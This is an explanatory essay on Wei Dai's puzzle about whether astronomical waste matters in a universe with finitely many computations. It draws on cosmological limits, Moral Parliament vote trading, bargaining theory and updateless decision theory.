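# Wei Dai's puzzle about whether our universe's astronomical waste is too small to matter

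## Astronomical waste and the limits of computation in our universe

In October 2014 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and ethics, asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, whether the potential astronomical waste in our universe is too small to care about. Astronomical waste is the value lost when nobody uses the resources of the reachable universe to support worthwhile lives. Dai suggested that someone unsure about morality might have reason to disregard that loss, because the side of them that cares most about it would gladly have traded its influence in a universe of our size for influence in a far larger one. Nobody made that trade, but as Dai put it in a 2018 sequel, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, it would be rational to behave as if one had, since one should have made it.

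The "far larger" universe in the 2014 argument is our own universe as it might have turned out to be. Other universes that may actually exist are considered only in the sequel. The argument therefore depends on physics as well as ethics. The physical questions are how much our universe can hold and how sure anyone can be of that.

### Bostrom's argument

The term comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short philosophy paper on what is lost by delaying the settlement of space. Stars are now giving off energy that no one uses and that can't be recovered. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he assumed has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay means forgoing more than 10^13 lives. The figure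 is much higher if computers can run human minds. Bostrom assumed that machines around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a brain needs about 10^17, which gives roughly 10^29 lives forgone per second.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the waste from delay seems like a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could bring settlement forward by only years or decades. Extinction, or a collapse with no recovery, would lose all of those billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of either by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

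You don't have to be a strict utilitarian to accept this. Adding up everyone's welfare is enough, as long as you don't give a person's welfare less weight because many others exist or discount the future steeply. The conclusion is weaker for someone who thinks we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. That person has to weigh safety against speed, since faster progress might save people now alive. Bostrom also set aside, in a footnote, the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people, which commenters on Dai's post took up.

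### Moral uncertainty and the Moral Parliament

Astronomical waste matters most to total utilitarians, who believe that an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, wherever and whenever that well-being occurs. Many people find this view plausible without being sure of it. This is a case of moral uncertainty, which means having some credence in each of several conflicting moral theories. Someone might give total utilitarianism 30 percent credence and split the rest between a morality of individual rights and a view on which one's own life comes first.

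Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way for a person unsure which moral theory is right to decide what to do, and Dai uses it in his post. In their Moral Parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. With 30 of 100 seats, the utilitarian delegates cannot dictate anything, but they can trade votes on matters they care little about for votes on matters they care about more. Dai noticed that delegates could also trade across possibilities, giving up votes that apply if the universe is small for votes that apply if it is large, much as two imaginary people, Tom and Eve, do in the post.

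### Two sizes of universe

In Dai's example the universe allows either about 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3, and the two cases start out equally likely. The larger number needs some unpacking. Each additional arrow in the notation repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.
- 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, 3^(3^3), which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels.

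A power tower of only four 3s already has about 3.6 trillion digits, while 10^120 has 121. Dividing 3^^^3 by 10^120 leaves a number nobody could tell apart from the original. Dai said the figures were for illustration, and any sufficiently enormous number would have worked.

If a computer can run a mind, the number of operations available limits the number of lives, whatever those lives are like, so operations are a sensible unit. On Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power, a century of human experience takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, so 10^120 operations would be enough for about 3 × 10^93 such lives. A reader who doubts that simulated people would have experiences will want another unit, such as biological lives. That count is far smaller, but matter and time limit it too.

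### What 10^120 measures

Two well-known calculations arrive at 10^120, and they concern different things.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, started from a theorem of quantum mechanics: a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to all the matter within our horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us, and multiplied by the age of the universe, t. Because the universe has close to the critical density, which separates endless expansion from eventual collapse, the result simplifies to

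$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{t^2c^5}{G\hbar} = \left(\frac{t}{t_P}\right)^2$$

where t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. The universe is on the order of 10^60 Planck times old, hence 10^120. (Lloyd dropped factors of 2π and the like, so the exponent is approximate.) This is a limit on the past. It covers everything the matter inside the horizon can have computed since the big bang, and it rises with the square of the universe's age.

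Dai's premise is that life and deliberate computation must end after a finite time, with only some 10^120 operations done. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much information one observer could ever process from now on. They assumed exponential expansion at a constant rate H, in which anything beyond the horizon distance c/H recedes faster than light. The observer sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light, and these convert matter into radiation and beam it home. Energy from beyond half the horizon distance never arrives, so only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon contributes. Expansion also stretches the returning light, so on average only an eighth of the energy sent from that volume gets back. By their estimate, the observer collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. They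 noted that allowing for the matter still slowing the expansion would roughly double this.

A horizon of this kind emits faint radiation at around 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and a computer in those surroundings must use a minimum amount of energy to process each bit. Krauss and Starkman divided the 3.5 × 10^67 joules by that minimum and got a maximum of 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

They remarked on how close this comes to Lloyd's figure. The match is not very surprising, because apart from a numerical factor, their formula is Lloyd's with 1/H in place of t, and 1/H currently happens to be close to the age of the universe.

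So 10^120 is a fair figure for the quantity Dai needs, with one reservation. Only erasing information has to use energy, and a reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle avoid this. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a study of the long-term prospects of life, treats reversible computing as a promising way for a civilization to last forever, but also reports Krauss and Starkman's answer that any sophisticated information processing will eventually have to erase something. This seems right, since correcting errors erases information and no machine runs forever without errors. But it shows only that the total amount of computation is finite. If erasures are rare enough, the total might be much larger than 10^120.

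### Dark energy and the finite total

Dai recalled that people had not long ago thought unlimited computation was possible. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to achieve it. An expanding universe cools, and computing takes less energy in colder surroundings, so a civilization that hibernated for longer and longer periods could do an endless amount of thinking on a fixed supply of energy. In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) explain in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that Dyson's plan fails in such a universe because radiation from the cosmic horizon keeps the temperature above a minimum, so the energy needed for computation stops falling.

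Acceleration also puts most matter permanently out of reach. Sandberg and Manheim give the observable universe a radius of 46.5 billion light-years and the reachable part a radius of 14.5 billion, so only about 3 percent of the observable volume is reachable. Whether such a boundary exists depends on w, the ratio of pressure to density in whatever dominates the universe. If w stays below −1/3, the boundary exists and the supply of reachable matter is finite. The standard model of cosmology attributes the acceleration to dark energy with w constant at −1.

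Recent data cast some doubt on whether the expansion will continue forever. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) survey is using a telescope in Arizona to map almost 50 million galaxies. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reports distance measurements from the survey's first three years of data, which were among the results the team presented in March 2025. The expansion still appears to be accelerating, but the dark energy driving it seems to be weakening. If that continued, gravity might one day pull everything back together. Cosmologists disagree about how seriously to take this result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans of Edinburgh as "very convinced" by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge, told that the chance of a fluke is 1 in 50,000, is even more confident than those odds imply that the team's interpretation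 is wrong.

Newer measurements still hint that dark energy is changing, but they fall short of the five standard deviations physicists usually require for a discovery. In the latest DESI analysis, *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) found that changing dark energy fits better than constant dark energy at 2.7 standard deviations when they combined DESI with the cosmic microwave background, and at 3.2 when they added supernovae. Wong (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, added quasars whose light bends around foreground galaxies and got 2.3 to 2.5. The supernova data are a weak point. Turyshev (2026) showed in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* that small errors in their calibration can bias the estimate of how w changes. In *How much has DESI dark energy evolved since DR1?*, Ó Colgáin, Pourojaghi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the signal in DESI's own data may fade as the survey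 goes on.

Dai's premise depends on the future value of w, which the data do little to determine. In Wong's best fit, w is −0.85 today and rising. If that trend is extended forward, w would cross −1/3 when the universe is a little over twice its present scale. But the fitted formula describes the past, and Wong reports that the rate of change is consistent with zero. If w stayed at −0.85, the boundary would remain and the total would be finite.

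Fading dark energy would not necessarily make the total amount of computation infinite either. If the universe collapsed, Lloyd's analysis indicates that only a finite number of operations could be performed before the final crunch. The total might be infinite if dark energy died away and the expansion continued without it. But Sandberg and Manheim point out that matter would also have to last, which requires that protons not decay and that several other predictions about the distant future be wrong. They wrote that there was no evidence either way on whether w varies, but there is now some. Dai's argument starts from the premise that we have learned we live in the small universe. That conclusion is slightly less secure than it was in 2014, but it is still more likely to be right than wrong.

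### Finite value and infinite universes

Sandberg and Manheim conclude from these limits that any decision can affect only a finite amount of value. A finite region with finite energy has a finite number of possible states, so if value is a ranking of states, the best is only finitely many steps above the worst. They extend this to people who regard one good as infinitely better than another. Suppose there can be at most M units of each good. Then finite weights of 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)^2 for three goods ensure that a single unit of the best outweighs any possible amount of the other two. (They print M^2 + 1 for the last weight, which is slightly too small, but the error doesn't affect their conclusion.) Their limits are generous but still far below 3^^^3. They put the number of quantum states of the visible universe at about e^(10^123), which is less than a tower of five 3s.

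Some commenters on Dai's post thought this approach was mistaken. One held that the universe is almost certainly infinite, because observers like us would be much more common in infinite universes than in finite ones. Another replied that the universe's total size doesn't matter when expansion confines us to a finite part of it. That reply is enough for a trade over resources, since delegates have no use for votes about galaxies nobody can reach.

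The first commenter also made an argument that is harder to dismiss. If there is any non-zero probability that our universe can support infinite computation, then the expected amount of computation is infinite. A critic asked where the non-zero probability comes from. If it comes from a general rule that nothing has probability zero, then every action also has some chance of infinite good and some chance of infinite harm, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. The commenter replied with a guess that most physicists would give an infinite universe much better odds than 1 in 10,000. That may be right, but an infinite universe does not guarantee that infinite computation is within reach.

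Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance they are wrong about the physics could outweigh every other consideration. One of their replies is that a probability is meaningless for decisions if it is so small that no possible evidence could persuade a person that the event had happened. This rules out the more extreme cases, but not the possibility that dark energy fades away, which is unlikely though telescope observations might one day support it. Some of Dai's commenters preferred to bound utility, so that value cannot rise above some limit however large the universe is, while others found this artificial.

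Sandberg and Manheim's other reply is that when theories' delegates bargain in the parliament, one theory's delegates can't take over the decision merely by declaring the stakes infinite, because their share of seats depends only on the theory's probability. But they can offer nearly everything they have in the small universe for a few more votes in the large one.

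## The trade between moral views over the size of the universe

### Tom and Eve

In Dai's example, Tom is a total utilitarian who barely discounts the future, so a life a billion years from now matters to him about as much as a life today. Eve is an egoist with a fairly high discount rate, and she cares about her own life over the next few decades. Both think a small universe and a large one are equally likely, and they make a deal before finding out which one they live in. If the universe is small, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is large, Eve gives Tom $100,000.

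In dollars this is a terrible deal for Tom. Eve has an even chance of gaining $1 million and an even chance of losing $100,000, so she gains $450,000 on average, and Tom loses the same amount. But Tom only wants money for the good it can do. He would spend it on raising the chance of what Dai calls a "positive Singularity", meaning that the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people turns out well, and much more depends on that in a large universe. Let R be Tom's value ratio, the number of times more good a dollar does, by his standards, in the large universe than in the small one. If a dollar in the small universe counts as one unit of good, Tom's expected gain is

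$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100{,}000\,R) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000)$$

which is positive whenever R is more than 10.

So 3^^^3 is far more than the argument needs. A universe with room for a hundred times as many lives would be enough, if a dollar changed the odds of a good outcome by the same amount in both. If a dollar were less effective in the large universe, R would be smaller, but with Dai's numbers it could be a trillion times less effective and Tom should still accept. (This assumes that value keeps growing with size, which people who favor bounded utility deny.)

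The odds don't have to be even, either. Let p be the probability of a large universe, S the amount Tom pays if the universe is small, and L the amount Eve pays if it is large. Eve gains on average if (1 − p)S is more than pL, and Tom gains if pRL is more than (1 − p)S. Both gain when

$$\frac{1-p}{pR} < \frac{L}{S} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Some deal therefore exists whenever R is above 1 and neither size is certain. On Dai's terms, where L is a tenth of S, Eve gains if p is below about 91 percent, and Tom gains if R is above 10(1 − p)/p. That threshold is 990 if the large universe has a 1 percent chance, and about 10 million if it has one chance in a million. Both are tiny compared with 3^^^3 divided by 10^120.

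They could have agreed on many prices other than $100,000. At even odds, Eve should be willing to pay up to $1 million, or somewhat less if losing money would hurt her more than gaining it would help. Tom should accept the promise of as little as a fraction of a cent in exchange for his $1 million.

### Selling votes in the parliament

Someone with moral uncertainty is partly like Tom and partly like Eve. Suppose their Moral Parliament has 100 delegates. Fifty are total utilitarians, and the other fifty represent views on which astronomical waste matters little. Each delegate has one vote to use if the universe is small and another to use if it is large.

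Vote trading was part of the model before Dai's post. Bostrom (2009) expected it to let the delegates of even a theory with 10 percent credence win on some issues they consider extremely important. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021), the fullest account of the model, recommends a voting rule that keeps the arithmetic simple. Delegates bargain and vote as if an option with 30 percent of the votes had a 30 percent chance of winning, although, unknown to them, the option with the most votes wins. They therefore treat each of the 100 votes as adding one percentage point to an option's chance of winning. Under ordinary majority rule, the 51st vote would be worth far more to them than the 50th.

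Say the utilitarians sell all 50 of their small-universe votes for k large-universe votes. To the other delegates a vote is worth about the same in either universe, so at even odds they gain if k is below 50. The utilitarians gain if k is above 50/R. Once R is more than 50, both sides do better at any whole number from 1 to 49. For other probabilities the range is

$$\frac{50(1-p)}{pR} < k < \frac{50(1-p)}{p}$$

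with k never above 50, since the others have no more to sell. If the large universe had a 90 percent chance, the others would part with at most 5 votes.

Whatever the terms of the trade, the utilitarians give up all their votes in the small universe, leaving the other delegates with all 100. We appear to live in the small universe. Dai concluded that if his own parliament had made such deals when unlimited computation still seemed possible, delegates who care little about astronomical waste would now control it.

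### Whether the utilitarians would sell every vote

The utilitarians would stop trading once they held every vote in the large universe, because there would be nothing left to get. If a large universe and a small one are equally likely, reaching that point would take all their small-universe votes, since the others won't give up 50 large-universe votes for fewer than 50 small-universe ones. But if the large universe had only a 1 percent chance, the others would value all 50 of their votes there at about half a small-universe vote. Utilitarians who bargained hard could get them all for a single vote and keep 49. In general, hard bargaining can save some of the utilitarians' small-universe votes only if the person's credence in total utilitarianism is higher than the probability of a large universe.

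The terms they could get depend on the theory of bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, studied the Nash solution, which is standard in economics. When the two sides have equal weight, it picks the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get with no agreement. If each side keeps 50 votes when they fail to agree, then at even odds the product is proportional to (50 − k)(Rk − 50), which is greatest when k = 25 + 25/R. The utilitarians end up with about 75 votes in the large universe and none in the small one. Raising R from a thousand to 3^^^3 barely changes k, so enormous stakes don't get the utilitarians better terms.

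Under the same rule, the utilitarians also trade away all their small-universe votes in the 1 percent case once R is above about 200, because those votes are then worth so little to them compared with what they get in return. Dai's result therefore holds even when the odds are far from even, unless the utilitarians negotiate better than the Nash solution assumes.

### Larks's version

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks developed a more general version of the argument and thought the idea probably came from Dai. It starts with delegates who bargain before they know how influential their person will be. For a deontologist, who thinks the main thing is not to break moral rules oneself, everyone's conduct matters equally, because a president and a plumber can each lie or keep their word. An aggregative theory, such as total utilitarianism, adds up effects across the world, so the conduct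 of a few very influential people matters far more than everyone else's.

Larks supposes that impact follows a log-normal distribution, in which most people have modest effects and a few have very large ones. The least influential 75 percent of people then account for 75 percent of what the deontologist cares about but only about 38 percent of total impact. If the two views began with equal influence over everybody, they could agree that deontology governs those 75 percent and the aggregative theory governs the top 25 percent. Deontology's share of what it values would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the aggregative theory's from 50 to about 62. Ordinary people would mostly follow rules against lying and stealing, while leaders would maximize total welfare. The 38 percent figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in the logarithm of impact. If influence were more unequal, with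 a standard deviation of 2, the bottom 75 percent would have only about 9 percent of the impact, and the two views would gain more from trading.

This version depends on how quickly influence satisfies a theory's goal. Larks writes the deontologist's goal as a sum over people of impact raised to the power 0, and the aggregative goal as the same sum with a power of 1. A theory with a power of one half would fall in between. The lower the power, the more a theory's delegates prefer influence over many unimportant people to influence over a few important ones.

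Universes differ in size much as people differ in influence, so before learning any physics, delegates for aggregative theories might give up all their influence in finite worlds to control infinite ones. We have since found that the part of the world we can affect is finite, and in Larks's view "even kind of small", so under this trade we should give those theories less influence. Larks also describes this as lowering our credence in them, but the trade is only a reason to act on them less, not to think them less likely to be true. Theories that discount events far away in space or time would lose less influence, since on those theories a finite world matters nearly as much as an infinite one.

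Larks says that whether aggregative delegates would give up everything depends on their bargaining power, for instance how their weight compares with the prior probability of an infinite universe we can influence. This matches the condition for saving small-universe votes in Dai's parliament. Larks adds that under some theories, value might grow even faster with size than under total utilitarianism, for example exponentially. If those theories had significant credence, their delegates might trade for the votes in the largest universes, which could leave ordinary utilitarians with more influence in smaller ones, possibly including ours. Larks also says that infinite worlds may be logically impossible, or ethics may break down in them. If a world already contains infinite good, adding a finite amount doesn't change the total, so votes there may not be worth trading for. Dai's version avoids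 this last problem because 3^^^3 is finite.

Larks points out that delegates for the aggregative theories would be the keenest to trade, even though those theories lose their influence in the world we actually have. If anything, the arrangement is less fair to the other side, which may lose all influence in infinite worlds.

### Objections to letting delegates trade

One commenter on Dai's post objected that a parliament able to make deals could choose a single goal and follow it from then on, which would formally end the moral uncertainty. The commenter thought this would be wise only if the goal responded to later discoveries, so delegates should avoid unconditional transfers and agree on where resources go depending on what people learn. Another replied that neither side would want to keep that flexibility in every case. Eve's delegates want Tom's to have less power whatever happens, and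 Tom's will give up power in a short future to have more in an open-ended one. So both would vote for a deal that removes the flexibility if the future turns out to be short.

Dai's trade is in any case already conditional on a discovery, namely the size of the universe. The philosopher Harry Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, works out a similar contract in detail. A person has 100 units of some resource to spend now and a 20 percent chance of getting another 100 later. Their credence is split equally between two theories, and one of them regards the other's preferred use of the later units as disastrous. Its delegates let the other side decide how to spend everything now, in return for control of most of the later units if they arrive. Both sides gain if that control covers between about 65 and 86 of the 100 units, and Lloyd settles on the midpoint, about 75.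 (Lloyd doesn't think a contract based on outdated evidence should still bind.)

The parties to a conditional deal need a way to tell whether its condition has been met. Larks suggests that the theories' delegates might agree to devote a lot of resources to physics research to find out. Because physicists still dispute the future of dark energy, utilitarian delegates would have good reason to ask for more research before handing over their votes.

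A different response is to treat Dai's conclusion as evidence against the Moral Parliament. Dai said that it had made him more skeptical of the model, but he thought a ban on trade would cause problems for other approaches too. Without trade, a person is likely to choose an option even though all their moral theories rank some other option at least as high. In the parliament of 100, suppose the utilitarians swap their 50 small-universe votes for 25 large-universe ones. The other delegates' average across the two universes rises from 50 votes to 62.5. If R is more than 2, the utilitarians gain too, so a person who bans the swap is overruling every delegate.

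This is a strong argument for trade within a parliament, but maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids such choices without trade. This method scores each option by each theory, weights the scores by credence and adds them up, so an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative can never get the highest total. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of it to bargaining. But it needs a common scale for the values of different theories, and none is generally accepted. It can also let a theory with tiny credence determine decisions if the stakes are enormous under that theory. Even the small universe has room for some 10^93 lives, so total utilitarianism could easily dominate there too. The method removes Dai's puzzle but risks the fanaticism that the parliament was meant to prevent.

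Dai also raised the possibility that there is no right way to handle moral uncertainty. If what you should do is what an ideal version of you would advise, that version would presumably have settled the moral question and would tell you the answer. Dai compared asking how to act without that answer to asking how to make decisions when you can't understand basic decision theory. A commenter thought the second question had an answer, which is to follow rules of thumb from people who understand decision theory and are on your side.

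### One decision or many

A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that trading also raises a problem of timing. If the parliament starts over for each decision, delegates can't concede one decision in exchange for a later one, so they miss trades that all of them would welcome. If it meets once to settle every decision in a lifetime, no real person could work out what it would decide.

In a numerical example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. The table shows each theory's scores for the four combinations.

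| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | +10 |

If she bargains over each choice separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin both times, which gives each theory an average score of 0. If she considers them together, she lets the two die and funds work to prevent extinction, and each theory scores 9.

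Newberry and Ord develop this into a dilemma. Separate decisions can add up to a sequence that is worse than another available one according to every theory, because each theory's number of delegates depends only on credence, not on which decisions matter most under that theory. Combining more decisions reduces the problem, and combining all of them removes it, but the result offers "little or no practical guidance." They advise using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options fairly clear. This is workable but doesn't guarantee that a person will find the good swaps.

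Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give a more precise answer in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They propose that the options in any situation are the plans a person can decide on at that moment. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, but almost anyone could decide on both of Jenny's choices together.

By this standard Dai's trade is easy to include, since the plan has only two branches. The utilitarian delegates get more say if the universe is large and none if it is small. It is less clear what should happen if the person later changes their mind about ethics. Someone might trade away all their utilitarian votes when they have 50 percent credence in total utilitarianism, then become almost certain that it is true. The commenter who raised the timing problem suggested that delegates could bargain over plans with a branch for every way the person's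 credences might change, weighted by probability, but conceded that this would be "even more messy."

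## Whether a deal that was never made should bind

The delegates in Dai's Moral Parliament never made a deal like Tom and Eve's. He wrote that he still seemed to care about astronomical waste even when he pretended to be certain that the universe allows at most 10^120 operations. Either his Moral Parliament wasn't active when unlimited computation looked possible, or its delegates weren't smart enough to trade. His utilitarian delegates therefore still have their votes, and he wondered whether they should behave as if they had traded them away.

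The idea that a deal that was never made should bind comes from a principle in decision theory that an agent should do whatever it would have committed itself to doing if it had had the chance. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an agent that has made no commitment, realizes it would have liked to, and "decides to act in accordance with that commitment anyway." The paper's term for this is updatelessness.

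### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test of the idea is *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of the game until now, so you couldn't commit to paying beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov added that even if there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in practically all of them, so you can't tell yourself that another version of you is collecting the $10,000.

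Now that the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and gains you nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Tom is in much the same position if we live in the small universe. The table gives his gains in units of the good a dollar does there, and R is his value ratio.

| | Nesov's coin | Tom's universe |
|---|---|---|
| When the payment is due | Tails | Small universe |
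| Payment | $100 | $1 million |
| Reward in the other case | $10,000 | $100,000, each dollar worth R times as much |
| Expected gain from paying, before learning | $4,950 | 50,000R − 500,000 |
| Gain from paying, after learning | −$100 | −1,000,000 |

### Updateless decision theory

Dai worked through Nesov's problem later that year in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced what is now called updateless decision theory (UDT). He imagined a decision procedure, S, that takes all of an agent's memories and observations as input X and returns a decision Y. An ordinary procedure would use X to revise its probabilities, drop the possibilities that X rules out, and choose the best action for those that remain. UDT instead keeps every possibility. It represents each way the world might be as a program, some of which run S, and works out what would happen in all of them if S returned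 Y for X. It then picks the Y with the best total, weighting each program by its original probability.

In Nesov's game, the answer "give $100" loses $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, that answer makes Omega more likely to predict that the player would give the money, and so more likely to pay out $10,000. Let q be the increase in the chance that Omega pays. Giving the $100 is better whenever 10,000q is more than 100, so q only has to be above 1 percent. Omega could be a poor predictor and giving the $100 would still be better under UDT.

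LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page describes the best agent as the one whose policy, a mapping from observations to actions, looks best according to its prior beliefs. Such an agent still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an agent has to give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. The best policy is to answer with the fraction of remaining balls that are red, as ordinary updating would. UDT differs from ordinary updating only when what the agent does in one situation affects what happens in another. Even if Tom were certain that he lives in the small universe, UDT would have him give the large one half the weight in deciding whether to pay.

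*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defends choosing policies because an agent who does so can always imitate one who conditions on observations, while the reverse isn't true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example that doesn't need a being like Omega. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. If she shows every low card, hiding a card reveals that it is high. To keep a high card secret, she has to hide low cards too, even though once she is holding a low card, she would do better to show it.

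The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the standard reply, that irrational people sometimes do better, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box only for people it expects to leave the $1,000 in the box next to it. People who would leave the $1,000 tend to get rich. But anyone looking at two full boxes gains $1,000 by taking both, and Schwarz thinks taking both is the rational choice. By the same reasoning, Tom may wish he had been bound to pay, but he has no reason to pay now.

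A commenter on LessWrong tried to break the tie with a symmetrical game, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who pay always finish $9,900 ahead, while people who refuse get nothing. This is a good argument for caring about what would have happened, but it doesn't settle Tom's case, because in the small universe he ends up $1 million poorer and gets nothing in return.

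### Whether Eve would have paid

In Nesov's game, Omega connects the two outcomes by predicting what you would do, but Tom and Eve have no such predictor. If they never made the deal, Tom's payment in the small universe makes sense only if it is evidence that Eve would have paid in the large one, or makes that more likely in some other way. If q is again the increase in that likelihood, Tom gains on average when qR is more than 10. With R anywhere near 3^^^3, any q large enough to write out as a decimal is enough, but q could also be zero.

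The connection is more plausible when Tom and Eve are two sides of one person. Someone who honors unmade deals in a small universe would probably honor them in a large one, since they would think the same way in both. But Eve's side has a motive to default because she is an egoist. Once she learned that the universe is large, paying would cost her $100,000 for the benefit of an Eve who doesn't exist. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai later listed values that refer to oneself, called indexical values, among UDT's unsolved problems. Agents who have them may not want to stick to their earlier plans. UDT assumes that agents don't have such values, though humans seem to. If Eve's delegates would have gone back on the deal, Tom's have no reason to keep it.

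People would also struggle to estimate q. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and so treat the connection between its decisions and someone else's as a mathematical problem. Dai pointed out in the same list that humans can't do this.

### Dai's doubts about the step

When a commenter asked what the argument was against following UDT here, Dai replied that he didn't know of a specific one. He hesitated because the conclusion was counterintuitive, UDT might be wrong in general, and nobody really knew what its mathematics implied for humans. The mathematics was also unfinished. UDT needs an account of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out. The 2009 post had only a placeholder for this, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the right beliefs.

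He doesn't seem to have grown more confident since. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* he granted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument "for various reasons," and in the later list he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. But he still thought the question mattered. When richard_ngo (2019), in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, asked for better accounts of the moral parliament model, Dai answered that his 2014 question was a central open problem for the model and for moral uncertainty in general, and that he found it strange that philosophers had done so little work on it.

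UDT is also hard to apply to Dai's own case. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Someone who had never thought about trades between moral theories had no plan for what to do if the expansion of the universe turned out to be accelerating. To apply UDT, they have to imagine a better-informed earlier self and decide how much that self would have known.

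### Inability to pay and ordinary updating

One commenter argued that the deal fails because a person might be unable to keep it. In the large universe, Eve's side would owe much more work on the long-term future, but people who make huge sacrifices tend to become miserable and unproductive. If human nature makes the large-universe half of the bargain impossible, the small-universe half isn't owed.

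The principle is right, since nobody should give something up in return for what can't be delivered. But Tom's side would settle for as little as one extra vote in the large universe, so the objection works only if the person could do nothing more for the long-term future there, perhaps because they were already doing as much as they could sustain. Few people with an evenly split parliament are in that position, and Eve could pay in money anyway.

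The same commenter doubted that the argument needs UDT. Suppose a philanthropist who is unsure how large the universe is plans to split a fortune equally between near-term and long-term causes. If they learn that the universe is large, they should move money to the long-term causes, which now look more valuable, and if they learn that it is small, they should move money to the near-term ones. Ordinary updating therefore seems to give Dai's result without any imaginary deals.

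Updating does push in the same direction, but not nearly as far. Even in the small universe, with its 3 × 10^93 possible lives, a donation that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10^50 would save 3 × 10^43 lives on average, and no near-term cause can save more people than are alive. If value is proportional to the number of operations, a total utilitarian should give everything to long-term causes in either universe. Learning the size of the universe isn't evidence against total utilitarianism, so its delegates in the parliament keep their 50 votes unless they trade them.

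The commenter would have a better case if value grew much more slowly than size, though that would no longer be total utilitarianism. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of lives, for example, 3 × 10^93 lives would be worth only about nine times as much as ten billion. Near-term causes could then lose in the large universe but compete in the small one, since one donor has so little effect on whether humanity survives.

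### How much ignorance to assume

A deal that was never made has no date, so we have to decide how much the parties would have known when they agreed to it. Dai raised a difficult version of this problem in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In it, you are an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi, found that it is odd, and given you control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have created a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and given it to an agent that wants only staples. That agent now asks you to hand over your universe. It argues that you would have agreed to swap before you knew the digit, because an even chance of 10^20 paperclips is better than an even chance of 10^10.

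This has the same structure as Tom and Eve's deal, except that the digit could not have been different. If you should hand over the universe, Dai asked, should you also honor deals you would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2? If you shouldn't hand it over, would it have been a mistake to agree to the swap before you knew the digit?

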